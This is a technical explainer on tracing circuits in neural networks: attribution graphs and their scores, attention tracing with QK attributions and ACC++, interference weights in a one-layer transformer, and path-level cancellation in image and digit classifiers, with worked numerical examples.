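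A feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges, and an active feature's output equals its input. As in a ReLU network, we can substitute these sums into one another until only embeddings and error nodes remain. With signed weights, each logit is then an exact sum over chains of features.

### Adding up the chains

Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, and far more chains. To measure the chains' total strength, Ameisen and colleagues replace each edge weight with its absolute value and divide it by the total going into the target, so that every node's inputs sum to 1. Let A be the matrix of these shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source.

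The strength of a chain is the product of its shares. For chains of two edges, we add up the products over every possible middle node m:

(A²)_ts = Σ_m A_tm A_ms

*SCAN* (2026) uses the same argument to extend the sum to longer chains. A³ contains all the chains of three edges, and so on, so the total influence is

B = A + A² + A³ + …

Every edge leads to a later part of the computation, so the graph has no cycles. With n nodes, no chain can have more than n − 1 edges, which means that Aⁿ is zero and the series stops. Multiplying out gives

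(I − A)(I + A + A² + … + Aⁿ⁻¹) = I − Aⁿ = I

The second bracket is therefore the inverse of I − A, and

B = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Suppose the output takes 0.4 of its input from the embedding and 0.6 from a feature, and the feature takes everything from the embedding:

| Source | One edge (A) | Two edges (A²) | Total influence on the output (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.4 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 1.0 |
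| Feature | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

We can also read B as a set of probabilities. If we walk backwards from the output, choosing each incoming edge with a probability equal to its share, the output's row of B gives the probability of visiting each node. In the example, every walk ends at the embedding, and 60% pass through the feature.

### How much ends in error nodes

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a backward walk can end at one. The replacement score is the probability that it ends at an embedding instead. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence. (This is different from the completeness of a sum over paths, which the error nodes guarantee.)

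If the feature in the example takes 0.3 of its input from an error node and 0.7 from the embedding, the replacement score is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.82, and the completeness score is (1 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.7)/1.6 = 0.89. The gap between the two scores widens with longer chains, because each added step gives a walk another chance to hit an error node.

Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for one prompt on the 18-layer model, along with those of ordinary transcoders, whose features write only to their own layer:

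| Transcoder | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| One per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are nearly equal, so the difference in replacement scores probably comes from differences in path length. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 edges with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the others. If each step avoids error nodes with a probability equal to the completeness score, the expected replacement scores are 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40, which are close to the actual scores.

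Shorter paths aren't necessarily more faithful to the original model. On a prompt about capital cities, the per-layer graph contained a seven-step chain of "Copenhagen" features activating one another, which the cross-layer graph reduced to features in the first layer. If the original model amplifies the concept step by step, the cross-layer graph omits those steps, despite its better score.

A perfect replacement score is also easy to get. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), graphs built from all of a model's own neurons score 1.0, because there is no reconstruction error. The score is informative only when the graphs compared have similar numbers of active units. With 10 to 100 active units, one family of transcoders did better than the model's strongest neurons, but another did not.

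Most of the error comes from the middle layers. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. With ten active features per token in every layer, the transcoders left 5–12% of the variance unexplained in the first few layers but over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Letting the layers share a total of 360 active features improved both graph scores, although the average unexplained variance fell only from 27.64% to 27.07%.

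Averages can hide individual prompts on which the method fails completely. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware written in scrambled capital letters, and Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace where the refusal came from.

### Pruning by total influence

Even with sparse features, a full graph is too large to read. Ameisen and colleagues prune it in two steps:

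1. Rank the nodes by their influence on the output tokens, weighting each token by its probability. Keep the top nodes that together hold 80% of the total.
2. Recalculate the influence in the smaller graph. Score each edge by its share of the target's input times the target's influence, and keep the top edges that together hold 98% of the total.

This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges. The researchers call the thresholds arbitrary. An 80% threshold also doesn't mean that the remaining nodes explain 80% of a logit, because a long chain counts once for every node on it. For one prompt, they report how the node threshold changes the result, with pruned nodes counted as errors:

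| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, released an open-source version of the method for models with up to 14 billion parameters.

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Haiku's graph had three main routes. One worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9, and the other two estimated the size of the sum at different levels of precision. To test this, the researchers set the features for the final 6 to the negative of their usual values. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, so only the last digit changed. Suppressing the 9 instead gave 91. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the 98, but it would have given 92 in the second case.

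More systematic tests also gave mixed results. Over 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect that ablating the first had on the second. Influence over all paths also predicted a feature's effect on the output better than its direct edge did. But when the researchers perturbed both the local replacement model and the original, the effects matched reasonably well after one layer (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) and diverged over later layers. Agreement on direct edges is weak evidence because the intervention method, with attention frozen, almost guarantees it. The real test is whether indirect effects match.

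### Paths of opposite sign

The absolute values in A remove the difference between promoting and suppressing. Suppose a logit receives +5 through one feature and −4 through another, and both features take all their input from the same embedding. The embedding's net contribution is +1. The normalized shares are 0.56 and 0.44, so B gives the embedding an influence of 1.0. B would give the same values if the second contribution were +4, which would make the logit 9.

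If we kept the signs and divided by the true total, the shares would be 500% and −400%. Ameisen and colleagues mention another option, setting negative weights to zero, but this would give the first feature 100% and the second 0%. Using absolute values at least keeps both features in the graph, where a reader can check the signs of the original edges.

They can't recover contributions that cancel within an edge, for example when one head carries +3 from a source to a target and another carries −3.

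Suppression can also be missing from the graph entirely. In Haiku, features for well-known people or facts turn off "can't answer" features. A suppressed feature is inactive, so by default the graph includes neither a node for it nor the paths that suppressed it. The researchers found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about a known name, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, Michael Batkin.

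### Why a head attends where it does

An edge includes what the heads moved but not why they attended to the source. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts. In one of their examples, the prompt mentions visiting "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally". It leaves out the induction step, in which the model finds "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. On a multiple-choice question, the graph shows that the model copied "B" from the list of options, but not how it identified B as the correct answer.

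Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this with QK attributions, which expand attention scores as Elhage and colleagues did for two-layer models, but over features. If the stream is Σ_i f_i u_i at the current position and Σ_j g_j v_j at the source, where f and g are activations and u and v are feature vectors, the score is

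Σ_i Σ_j f_i g_j (u_iᵀ W_QK v_j)

plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors. With 100 active features at each position, a head's score for that one pair of positions has 10,000 feature terms. The researchers rank them by size and read the largest.

They also need to know which heads carried an edge, which is difficult when a single edge combines billions of routes. To solve this, they train sparse autoencoders, networks that break the residual stream itself into features, at every layer. Edges then run only between neighbouring layers, so no edge can contain a chain of heads. However, edges through MLP layers are no longer linear, so the new graphs lose part of the exact sum that the transcoders had made possible.

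In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads matched features for names of aunts and uncles at both positions. They also tended to attend to names in general. When the researchers removed the aunt-and-uncle feature at "Sally" from what these heads compared, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. This required changing about 3–10% of the model's heads. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many, probably because the other heads otherwise compensate.

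On the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to tokens with "correct answer" features. When Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attended from the colour to "banana" if the two matched, and others if they didn't. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the input to these heads' queries changed the answer from yes to no. Unexpectedly, Haiku did not seem to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question.

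QK attributions explain attention scores but not the attention pattern. A head may attend to one token because the alternatives scored lower, and Kamath and colleagues still have to look for such cases by hand. Single heads may also be the wrong units to study. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained features that could move information through combinations of heads in one layer of the 18-layer model. When they restricted each feature to one head, they needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. If models spread a single attention behaviour over several heads, explaining each head separately describes only parts of that behaviour.

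### Tracing signals behind attention

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace attention without training any replacement. Their method, ACC++, uses the singular value decomposition of a head's QK matrix, which rewrites the score as

Σ_k (x_dᵀ u_k) σ_k (v_kᵀ x_s)

Here x_d is the stream at the attending position and x_s is the stream at the position it attends to. Each k is a separate channel, in which the head compares one direction u_k at the attending position with one direction v_k at the attended position. A signal is what one earlier component writes into one channel.

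For each attention weight being traced, ACC++ ranks the signals by integrated gradients computed through the softmax. It removes them in that order, recalculating the weight each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges, and ACC++ repeats the procedure for the heads that produced them. Because it uses the weight after the softmax, it accounts for competition between positions. It also handles redundancy better than removing each signal separately. In the earlier softmax example, where either of two terms alone raised an attention weight from 0.5 to 0.88, ACC++ with a threshold of 0.6 would remove and record both.

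Franco and colleagues compared the resulting graphs with those from an earlier version, ACC, which used a linear approximation instead of the softmax. These are the averages on the indirect-object task:

| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

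The smaller graphs still meet the method's own test: removing the signals stops the head from attending. Most signals used only one channel. A language model wrote a short description of each signal, and a judging model checked whether the description fitted texts where the signal was strong better than it fitted random texts. By this measure, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models. A signal counts as interpretable here if its description fits better than chance, even if the fit is loose.

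The signals also revealed differences that a list of heads would not show. In GPT-2 small, the name mover 9.9 helps find the right name whichever name comes first, but it receives different signals in the two cases. When the right name comes second, four heads mark it as the second item in a pair. When it comes first, 9.9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure. Circuits in GPT-2 small fell into two clear groups by name order, while those in Pythia-160M grouped by the wording of the sentence.

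ACC++ needs only one forward pass and no comparison prompt, but it doesn't trace back through MLP layers. If an MLP wrote the signal that attracted a head's attention, the graph includes the MLP but not the earlier components that caused it to write that signal.

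## A one-layer transformer with every path written out as weights

An edge in an attribution graph applies to a single prompt, but the matrices behind it are the same for every prompt. In principle, one could multiply these matrices and read the model's circuits from the products, but many of the products are large and do nothing useful. Olah, Turner and Conerly call them interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025), and say that avoiding them was the main reason for studying attribution graphs. Turner, Wu and Batson looked for them in a trained one-layer transformer, which is small enough to write out in full, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026).

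### Where interference weights come from

Virtual weights all run through the residual stream, so they can't all vary independently if the stream has fewer dimensions than there are parts to connect.

Suppose a network has to pass three numbers through two dimensions and return them unchanged. It can give each number its own direction in the plane, 120° from the others. The weight from each number to itself is then 1, but the weight from each number to either of the others is −0.5, when it should be 0. If only the first number is active, with a value of 1, the outputs are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU removes the errors. If the first two are both 1, each comes out as 0.5. The −0.5 weights are interference, which the network has only because there are fewer dimensions than numbers.

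Olah and colleagues trained small networks of this kind. In a simple version with 100 inputs and 20 dimensions, the same weights were clearly positive in two networks trained with different random seeds, but the networks' interference weights were unrelated. In a harder version, the useful and interfering weights overlapped in size, so ignoring small weights wasn't enough to separate them.

Turner and colleagues count a virtual weight as interference if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions, meaning that removing it doesn't make the loss worse. They also considered comparing each weight with the weight an ideal, uncompressed network would have, but rejected this definition because nobody knows the ideal weights of a language model.

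### The six families

The transformer has 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a context of 1,024 tokens. Its residual stream is 256 wide, and its single layer has four attention heads and an MLP with 1,024 ReLU neurons. It has no normalization, so nothing rescales the paths differently on different texts. It was trained on about 98 million tokens of English text and code.

Turner and colleagues replace the MLP's neurons with a transcoder that has 4,096 sparse features. They include an error term e, as in Haiku's graphs, so the expanded model gives the same logits as the original. Unlike those graphs, the expanded model does this on any text.

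Position vectors enter the stream along with the token embeddings, unlike in Elhage and colleagues' models, so positions have their own paths to the features and logits. The input x at each position therefore has 5,120 entries, one for every token and every position. Two of them are 1 and the rest are 0. The matrix W_EP turns x into a stream vector. For head h, let m^h be the sum of the inputs at the positions it attends to, weighted by its attention pattern. Leaving out constants,

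logits = W_U W_EP x + Σ_h W_U W_OV^h W_EP m^h + W_U W_dec f + W_U e

f = JumpReLU(W_enc W_EP x + Σ_h W_enc W_OV^h W_EP m^h)

Here f contains the feature activations, and W_enc and W_dec are the matrices through which features read and write. These equations contain five families of virtual weights, and the attention scores need a sixth:

| Family | Product of matrices | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
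| Tokens to logits | W_U W_EP | 21.0 million |
| Tokens to features | W_enc W_EP | 21.0 million |
| Features to logits | W_U W_dec | 16.8 million |
| Tokens through heads to logits | W_U W_OV^h W_EP | 83.9 million |
| Tokens through heads to features | W_enc W_OV^h W_EP | 83.9 million |
| Attention scores | W_EPᵀ W_QK^h W_EP | 104.9 million |

The total is about 331 million, over 100 times the original number of parameters, because every pair of endpoints now has its own entry.

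### Three paths that each favour a wrong token

The training text includes academic titles in capitals, and the model can complete ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after the token "IN", even though none of its three main paths ranks "E" first. The direct path, which combines the current token and its position, ranks " Mrs" highest, the attention path ranks "ely" highest, and the MLP path ranks "ATION" highest.

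"E" has the highest total logit because it is the only continuation whose logit all three paths raise by a fair amount. Suppose each path adds 5 to the logit of its own top continuation, 3 to that of "E", and 0 to those of the other two paths' top continuations. "E" then has a total of 9, while each of the others has 5.

Oddly, the attention path gives its highest score to a lower-case token, although every token so far has been in capitals. If we ignore position, the largest weight from the token "IN" goes to "utions". In the training set, "utions" never follows "IN", so whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Other paths limit the harm by lowering the logit of "utions". Turner and colleagues believe this is the first interference weight demonstrated in a trained transformer by its effect on the training loss.

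### Measuring effectiveness

Turner and colleagues score each weight in two ways. Effectiveness is the size of a weight's effect on the model's predictions, whether good or bad. It estimates the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight:

effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)] = ½ E[aᵀFa], where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

The vector a is the weight's contribution to each logit, p contains the model's output probabilities, and E is an average over the training text. F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the probabilities are to small changes in the logits. The variance is zero if a weight raises all logits equally, which is the right result because the probabilities don't change.

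For a weight w that runs to a single logit j from a source with activation s, the formula simplifies to

½ w² E[s² p_j(1 − p_j)]

A large weight, such as the one from "IN" to "utions", can have little effect if the token it leads to is improbable. With a source activation of 1, a weight of 0.5 to a token with a probability of 0.2 scores 0.02 nats, while a weight of 2 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 scores only 0.0002 nats.

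The simplified formula takes little compute because the average doesn't depend on w. Turner and colleagues score a weight into a feature by recomputing the feature's activation without that weight. This also detects weights that keep a feature switched off, which attribution graphs leave out by default. For a weight in the attention scores, they calculate how removing it shifts the whole attention pattern, but treat repeated uses of the same token as independent and ignore changes in which features are active. With these approximations, forward passes over about 537 million tokens are enough to score all 331 million weights.

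### Measuring helpfulness

Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when one weight is ablated. It is positive if the weight improves the predictions and negative if it harms them. For a weight to a single logit, it equals

E[log(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw · 1(j is the correct token)]

where the last factor is 1 if token j comes next and 0 otherwise. If w is positive and j never comes next, only the logarithm remains, and it is negative. This is the case for "utions".

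We can use the formula to see when an effective weight is also helpful. The weight of 0.5 to a token with a probability of 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.02 nats. If the token comes next in 20% of such contexts, the weight's helpfulness is close to that, at 0.018 nats. If the token comes next in only 10% of them, the helpfulness is −0.032 nats. When the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies, the expected rise in loss equals the KL divergence, which can't be negative. Weights to the logits can therefore do harm only where the model's probabilities are wrong.

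Helpfulness takes as little compute to measure as effectiveness for the three families that end at the logits, but the other three contain about 210 million weights that would each need a separate ablation. The effects are also tiny. Random guessing has a loss of 8.32 nats and the trained model has 3.38, so if every weight contributed equally to the improvement, each would account for about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ nats. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it takes a lot of text to determine even the sign of a weight's overall effect. Turner and colleagues therefore measured a random sample of 7,765 weights over a billion tokens.

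### Large weights and useful weights

For "IN", sorting by effectiveness removes the confusing results. The weight to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the best weights from the same token. The top of the list consists of plausible endings in capitals, with "T" first and "E" second.

A weight's size is a poor guide to its effectiveness here, partly because the weights differ so little in size. The median weight from "IN" is about a third of the largest, while the median effectiveness is 1/10,000 of the maximum. Size is a better guide for a feature that responds to Chinese text. Its largest weights go to Chinese punctuation and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. These weights are helpful, and sorting by effectiveness instead of size hardly changes the list.

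In a third case, a feature responds mainly to word endings in French and other European languages, but its largest weights are for tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness ranks these weights lower, but the more effective connections still include both harmful and helpful weights.

To see whether this holds more widely, Turner and colleagues sampled another 1,111 weights from all six families, with extra weights from both ends of the effectiveness ranking. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss, those in the middle were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. Within each family, the most effective helpful weight scored at least ten times higher than any harmful one. A very high score is therefore good evidence that a weight is helpful, but a moderate score is weak evidence of whether it helps or harms.

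### The pruning curve

If most virtual weights were interference, removing them would leave a small model that a person could read. Turner and colleagues removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text that they had not used for scoring:

| Weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 nats |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 nats |
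| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 nats |

Pruning by weight size did much worse at every level. Even after removing 85% of the weights, the remaining 50 million are about 17 times the original model's parameter count. Removing 99% would bring the number down to roughly that count, but it damages the predictions badly.

A better ranking may not help much, because too many weights seem to be useful. In the random sample, 47.6% of weights had positive helpfulness and 12.7% had no effect. The first figure alone is weak evidence, since random noise would also make about half of the weights that had any effect look helpful. But the positive effects added up to about 13 times the negative ones, and tens of percent of the weights had a positive effect that was statistically distinguishable from zero. That is tens of millions of helpful weights, while the model has only 2.9 million parameters.

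Many of these help very little. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 2.43% of the weights would preserve 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and keeping 13.6% would preserve 99%. Even the smaller share is about 8 million weights. The estimate is rough because 2.43% of the sample is fewer than 200 weights. It also assumes that the effects of separate ablations add up.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) question this assumption in *Matryoshka attribution*. They rebuilt the harder toy model and learned an ordering of its weights by gradient descent. At each training step, their method keeps a random number of the top-ranked weights, suppresses the others, and adjusts the ranking to reduce the loss, so it tests weights in combination. Their ordering produced a better pruning curve than weight size or two earlier measures from Anthropic, and removing the worst weights brought the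 loss below that of the unpruned network.

This leaves some room for better pruning, whereas Turner and colleagues suspect that no way of scoring weights would do much better than theirs. But the toy model has only 16,384 virtual weights, and the comparison didn't include effectiveness as they define it.

### Position inputs that cancel

One feature in the transcoder activates strongly only on newline tokens, mostly in blocks of code that declare a series of variables or functions. The weight from the newline token to this feature is surprisingly small. The largest positive weights come from positions in the text, which suggests that the feature mainly tracks position.

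That reading is wrong because position reaches the feature along two paths, directly and through the attention heads, and changes in one nearly cancel changes in the other. Turner and colleagues measured both inputs across 271 texts and found that when the direct input rises by 1, the input through attention falls by 0.993 on average. Their sum is nearly constant and never exceeds about 30% of what the feature needs to activate. Ranking the direct weights by size therefore puts the inputs that matter least at the top.

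The useful information comes from earlier tokens. Newlines and other whitespace tokens attend to pieces of code such as "public" and ");", and receive similar amounts of input from them. But the other whitespace tokens have strongly negative direct weights to the feature, which offset this input. Suppose the feature needs an input of 5 to activate and attention supplies 6. A newline with a direct weight of 0.2 brings the total to 6.2 and activates the feature, while a space with a direct weight of −4 brings the total to 2 and leaves it inactive.

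The newline and whitespace weights are the most effective and helpful weights into this feature, so the scores support the right explanation. But these weights may score highly partly because their tokens are common. Each position occurs only once in every 1,024 tokens, so the weight from any one position has little effect on an average over the text, even if the position weights matter together. The measurement of the two summed inputs is stronger evidence that position matters little here.

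Inspecting the direct weights couldn't have revealed this cancellation, because the input through attention also depends on where the heads attend. Other experiments have measured such cancellation path by path.

### Reading path terms without running the model

A virtual weight describes a connection exactly, but it does not show how often the model uses that connection, whether other paths cancel it, or whether its target is ever plausible when its source is active, because these depend on the text. The largest weights can suggest what a path does, but this needs to be checked against activations or by ablation.

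For larger models, researchers rely on measures that need less computation. One is TWERA, which multiplies a virtual weight by the source's average activation, counting cases more heavily when the target is strongly active. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a small test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had to guess which of three to five similar features would change a model's answer when suppressed. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would score about 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when given only the texts that most strongly activated each feature, and 0.381 when also given each feature's strongest downstream connections according to TWERA. The improvement is modest and the test had only ten groups of features, but it suggests that weights combined with activation data contain information that the usual descriptions miss.

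Turner and colleagues think the greater problem is the choice of units. Suppose each of 100 tokens makes each of 100 other tokens more likely, because all of them are common in French. Writing this rule token by token takes 10,000 weights. Placing a single unit for French between the two groups reduces that to 200. The same model can therefore look dense in one set of units and sparse in another. Some of the transcoder's features respond to several unrelated things, and the four heads probably do too, so these units can be improved.

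Another approach is to make the weights sparse from the start. Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers in which most weights are zero. This rules out interference weights, but *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* notes that such models take a lot of compute to train. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main results and found evidence that the small circuits extracted from these models don't reflect what the models compute.

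Some of the one-layer results may not carry over to larger models. The transformer's loss was still falling when training ended, and Olah and colleagues found that interference weights became more structured when they trained toy networks for longer. The model also lacks the normalization that most language models use, and with only one attention layer it has no virtual heads or induction circuits. Adding a second layer of four heads would create 16 virtual heads with about 336 million weights from tokens to logits in total, more than all six families together.

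## Paths that cancel in image classifiers and language models

Two paths can nearly cancel, as the position inputs to one feature did in the one-layer transformer. To measure how much a set of path terms cancels, we can divide the sum of their absolute values by the absolute value of their sum:

cancellation ratio = Σ_p |C_p| / |Σ_p C_p|

Here C_p is the contribution of path p. The ratio is 1 if all contributions have the same sign, and it grows as opposing contributions cancel.

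### When the largest terms mislead

The two-layer numerical example had four path terms: 1, 1, −0.6 and −0.4. Their absolute values add up to 3 and the output is 1, so the cancellation ratio is 3. Keeping only the two largest terms gives 2, which is off by 1, the same error as keeping no terms and getting 0.

Keeping only the positive terms gives a larger error than keeping no terms when the ratio of the terms' summed absolute values to the output is above 3. If the output is T > 0 and the ratio is r, the positive terms add up to (r + 1)T/2 and the negative ones to −(r − 1)T/2. Keeping only the positive terms therefore gives an error of (r − 1)T/2, which equals T, the error from keeping none, when r = 3. For the terms +9, −8 and +1, the ratio is 18/2 = 9. Keeping only the largest term gives an error of 7, while keeping none gives an error of 2.

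The ratio also depends on how we divide the output. In the two-layer example, the first token's embedding contributes 0.2 and the second's contributes 0.8, so dividing the output by token instead of by path gives a ratio of 1. Merging terms never raises the ratio. A large number of terms can produce a high ratio by chance. If 16,384 terms of equal size had random signs, their sum would typically be about 128 times the size of one term, so the ratio would also be about 128.

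A high ratio is therefore weak evidence that a network computes something by subtraction, although some networks clearly do. In the image classifier InceptionV1, wheels at the bottom and windows at the top activate a car-detecting unit, while the same features in the opposite positions suppress it. Without the suppressing paths, the unit would presumably also respond to upside-down cars.

### Contributions that add up at every level

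To compare cancellation between paths, neurons and layers, we need contributions that have the same total at every level. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Faragalla and colleagues start from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and move in a straight line to the real input x. At a fraction α of the way, the input is x′ + α(x − x′). The total change in the output y is the integral of its derivative along this line:

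Δy = ∫₀¹ (dy/dα) dα

By the chain rule, dy/dα is a sum with one product of derivatives for each path. Integrating each product separately gives the contribution of that path:

C_p = ∫₀¹ (∂A_L/∂A_(L−1)) ⋯ (∂A₁/∂A₀) (∂A₀/∂α) dα

where A_l is the activation of the path's neuron in layer l. The contributions add up to Δy exactly, apart from numerical error in the integral. Integrating extends the earlier products of derivatives from very small changes to large ones.

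Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is equivalent to the one Lu and colleagues used to search for influence patterns in BERT. They add a guarantee that applies to any part of the network. The contribution of a neuron, an edge or a larger component is defined as the sum over all the paths through it. If we divide a neuron's paths into groups, with each path in exactly one group, the groups' contributions add up to the neuron's. In a layered network, the contributions of all the neurons in a layer likewise add up to Δy.

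The integral also removes the ambiguity in the earlier GELU example, where a neuron receives +2 along one path and −1 along another. If both inputs are zero at the baseline, the neuron's total input rises from 0 to 1, and the average slope of GELU over that range is 0.84. The two paths therefore contribute 1.68 and −0.84, with no remainder, and the cancellation ratio is 3.

This answer depends on the baseline. Suppose that at the baseline the first path carries 0 and the second carries −1. The total input then rises from −1 to 1, so the average slope is 0.5. The first path contributes 1, and the second contributes 0 because it doesn't change. The ratio therefore falls to 1.

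### Two strong paths with no net effect

Liu and colleagues illustrate path-level cancellation with a network that has two inputs, a and b. A hidden neuron c multiplies them, and the output is

d = a + b − ab

Each of the two inputs can reach d directly or through c, so there are four paths. With a baseline of zero, the inputs are αa and αb at a fraction α of the way from the baseline to their actual values. On the path from a through c, the derivative of d with respect to c is −1, the derivative of c with respect to a is αb, and the input changes at rate a. The product of these three terms is −αab, which integrates to −ab/2 as α goes from 0 to 1. The path from b through c also contributes −ab/2, and the direct paths contribute a and b.

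At a = 1 and b = 2, the output is 1. Input a contributes +1 directly and −1 through c, so its total contribution is zero, even though the contribution along each path is as large in magnitude as the whole output. The ratio is 5 if we split the output by path and 1 if we split it by input.

Setting a to zero raises the output from 1 to 2, even though a's total is zero. Increasing a raises the output near the baseline, where b is small, but lowers it near the real input, and the two effects average out to zero.

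The same network shows how path contribution differs from path patching and Shapley values. For path patching, the baseline serves as the comparison input. A Shapley value averages a path's patching effect over all possible settings of the other paths, which for four paths means eight settings. At a = 1 and b = 2, the methods give these results:

| Path | Path contribution | Patch this path only | Patch it after all the others | Shapley value |
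|---|---|---|---|---|
| a → d | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a → c → d | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| b → c → d | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| b → d | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |

Neuron c outputs zero if either of its inputs is zero. Patching one of its two paths removes the whole product, and patching the other then has no effect. Adding up the effects of patching each path alone counts the product twice, and adding up the effects of patching each path last omits it. Path contributions and Shapley values both add up to the true output because they give half of the product to each path.

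The two methods agree here because the output is linear in each path's input when the others are held fixed. They can disagree in a ReLU network. For example, the neuron from the GPT-2 section receives 3 along one path and −2 along another, with a baseline of zero. The path contributions are 3 and −2. For the Shapley values, adding the 3 first changes the output by +3 and then −2, while adding the −2 first changes it by 0 and then +1. Averaging over the two orders gives 2 for the first path and −1 for the second. Both pairs add up to the neuron's output of 1, but the cancellation ratio is 5 with path contributions and 3 with Shapley values.

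Exact Shapley values take far more computation than path contribution. With k paths, they require 2^(k−1) settings for each path, while path contribution needs only one backward pass for each step of the numerical integral.

### Finding the strongest paths

For one input and one integration step, a path's contribution is a product. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the strongest path becomes the longest path through a graph, which standard algorithms find quickly. With many integration steps, each path has a separate product for every step, and these algorithms no longer apply.

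Liu and colleagues use a best-first search instead. It builds paths from the input one neuron at a time and calculates an upper bound on the contribution of any complete path that starts with a given partial path. For integration step t, let v_t be the product so far, including the weight of the step. Let R_t be the largest product, in absolute value, of any continuation to the output. The bound is then

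|C_p| ≤ Σ_t |v_t| R_t

A single backward sweep finds R_t for every neuron, because the best continuation from a neuron consists of one edge followed by the best continuation from the next neuron. The search then works as follows:

1. Put all the partial paths in a queue, ordered by their bounds.
2. Take the first one and extend it by one neuron in every possible way.
3. Put the extended paths back in the queue with new bounds, or with their exact contributions if they are complete.
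4. When a complete path reaches the front of the queue, output it as the strongest path remaining.

The result in step 4 is guaranteed because every unfinished path in the queue has a bound no higher than that path's exact contribution.

Suppose a partial path has v_t = 0.5 in each of two steps, and the best continuation in each step has a product of 2. The bound is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. If the best continuation in each step has a product of zero in the other step, both complete paths contribute only 1. The search would then move on to another partial path with a bound of, say, 1.2 before accepting either complete path.

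On a laptop, the search took 11 minutes to find the 100,000 strongest of about 1.5 × 10²⁸ paths in a network with 12 hidden layers of 128 neurons. Running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of paths requested, but this is not guaranteed to continue in larger networks. Memory is already a problem, since the 12-layer search used up to 80 GB and a single neuron-level matrix of derivatives between layers of GPT-2 small would take 2.5 TB.

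A simpler search that keeps the most important neurons in each layer is much less efficient at finding the strongest paths. In a network with three hidden layers, it had to examine about 10,000 times as many paths as requested to find all the strongest ones. A search that kept the most important edges instead had to examine about 100 times as many paths as requested.

### The silent neuron

Liu and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They chose a first-layer neuron that is active on images of the digit 3 but contributes almost nothing to the logit for 3. On images of other digits, it consistently lowers that logit.

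The neuron has 128 × 128 = 16,384 paths to each logit, one for every pair of neurons in the next two layers. On images of 3, it contributes little because its positive and negative paths nearly cancel, not because they are all weak. The positive and negative totals are each about as large as in cases where the neuron strongly raises the logit for 9 or lowers the one for 8.

They chose this neuron partly because its activity and contribution had a low correlation, so it may be unusual. To see how common cancellation is, they repeated the measurement for all 128 neurons in the layer and all 100 combinations of image class and logit. Dividing a neuron's contribution into its 16,384 paths instead of its 128 outgoing edges typically roughly tripled the cancellation ratio. Two other networks trained from different random seeds gave nearly the same distribution. Some neurons had small totals because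 their paths were weak, and others because strong paths cancelled.

Splitting terms can never lower the ratio, so the threefold increase is less informative than it might seem. If the terms were equal in size and had random signs, going from 128 terms to 16,384 would raise the ratio about elevenfold.

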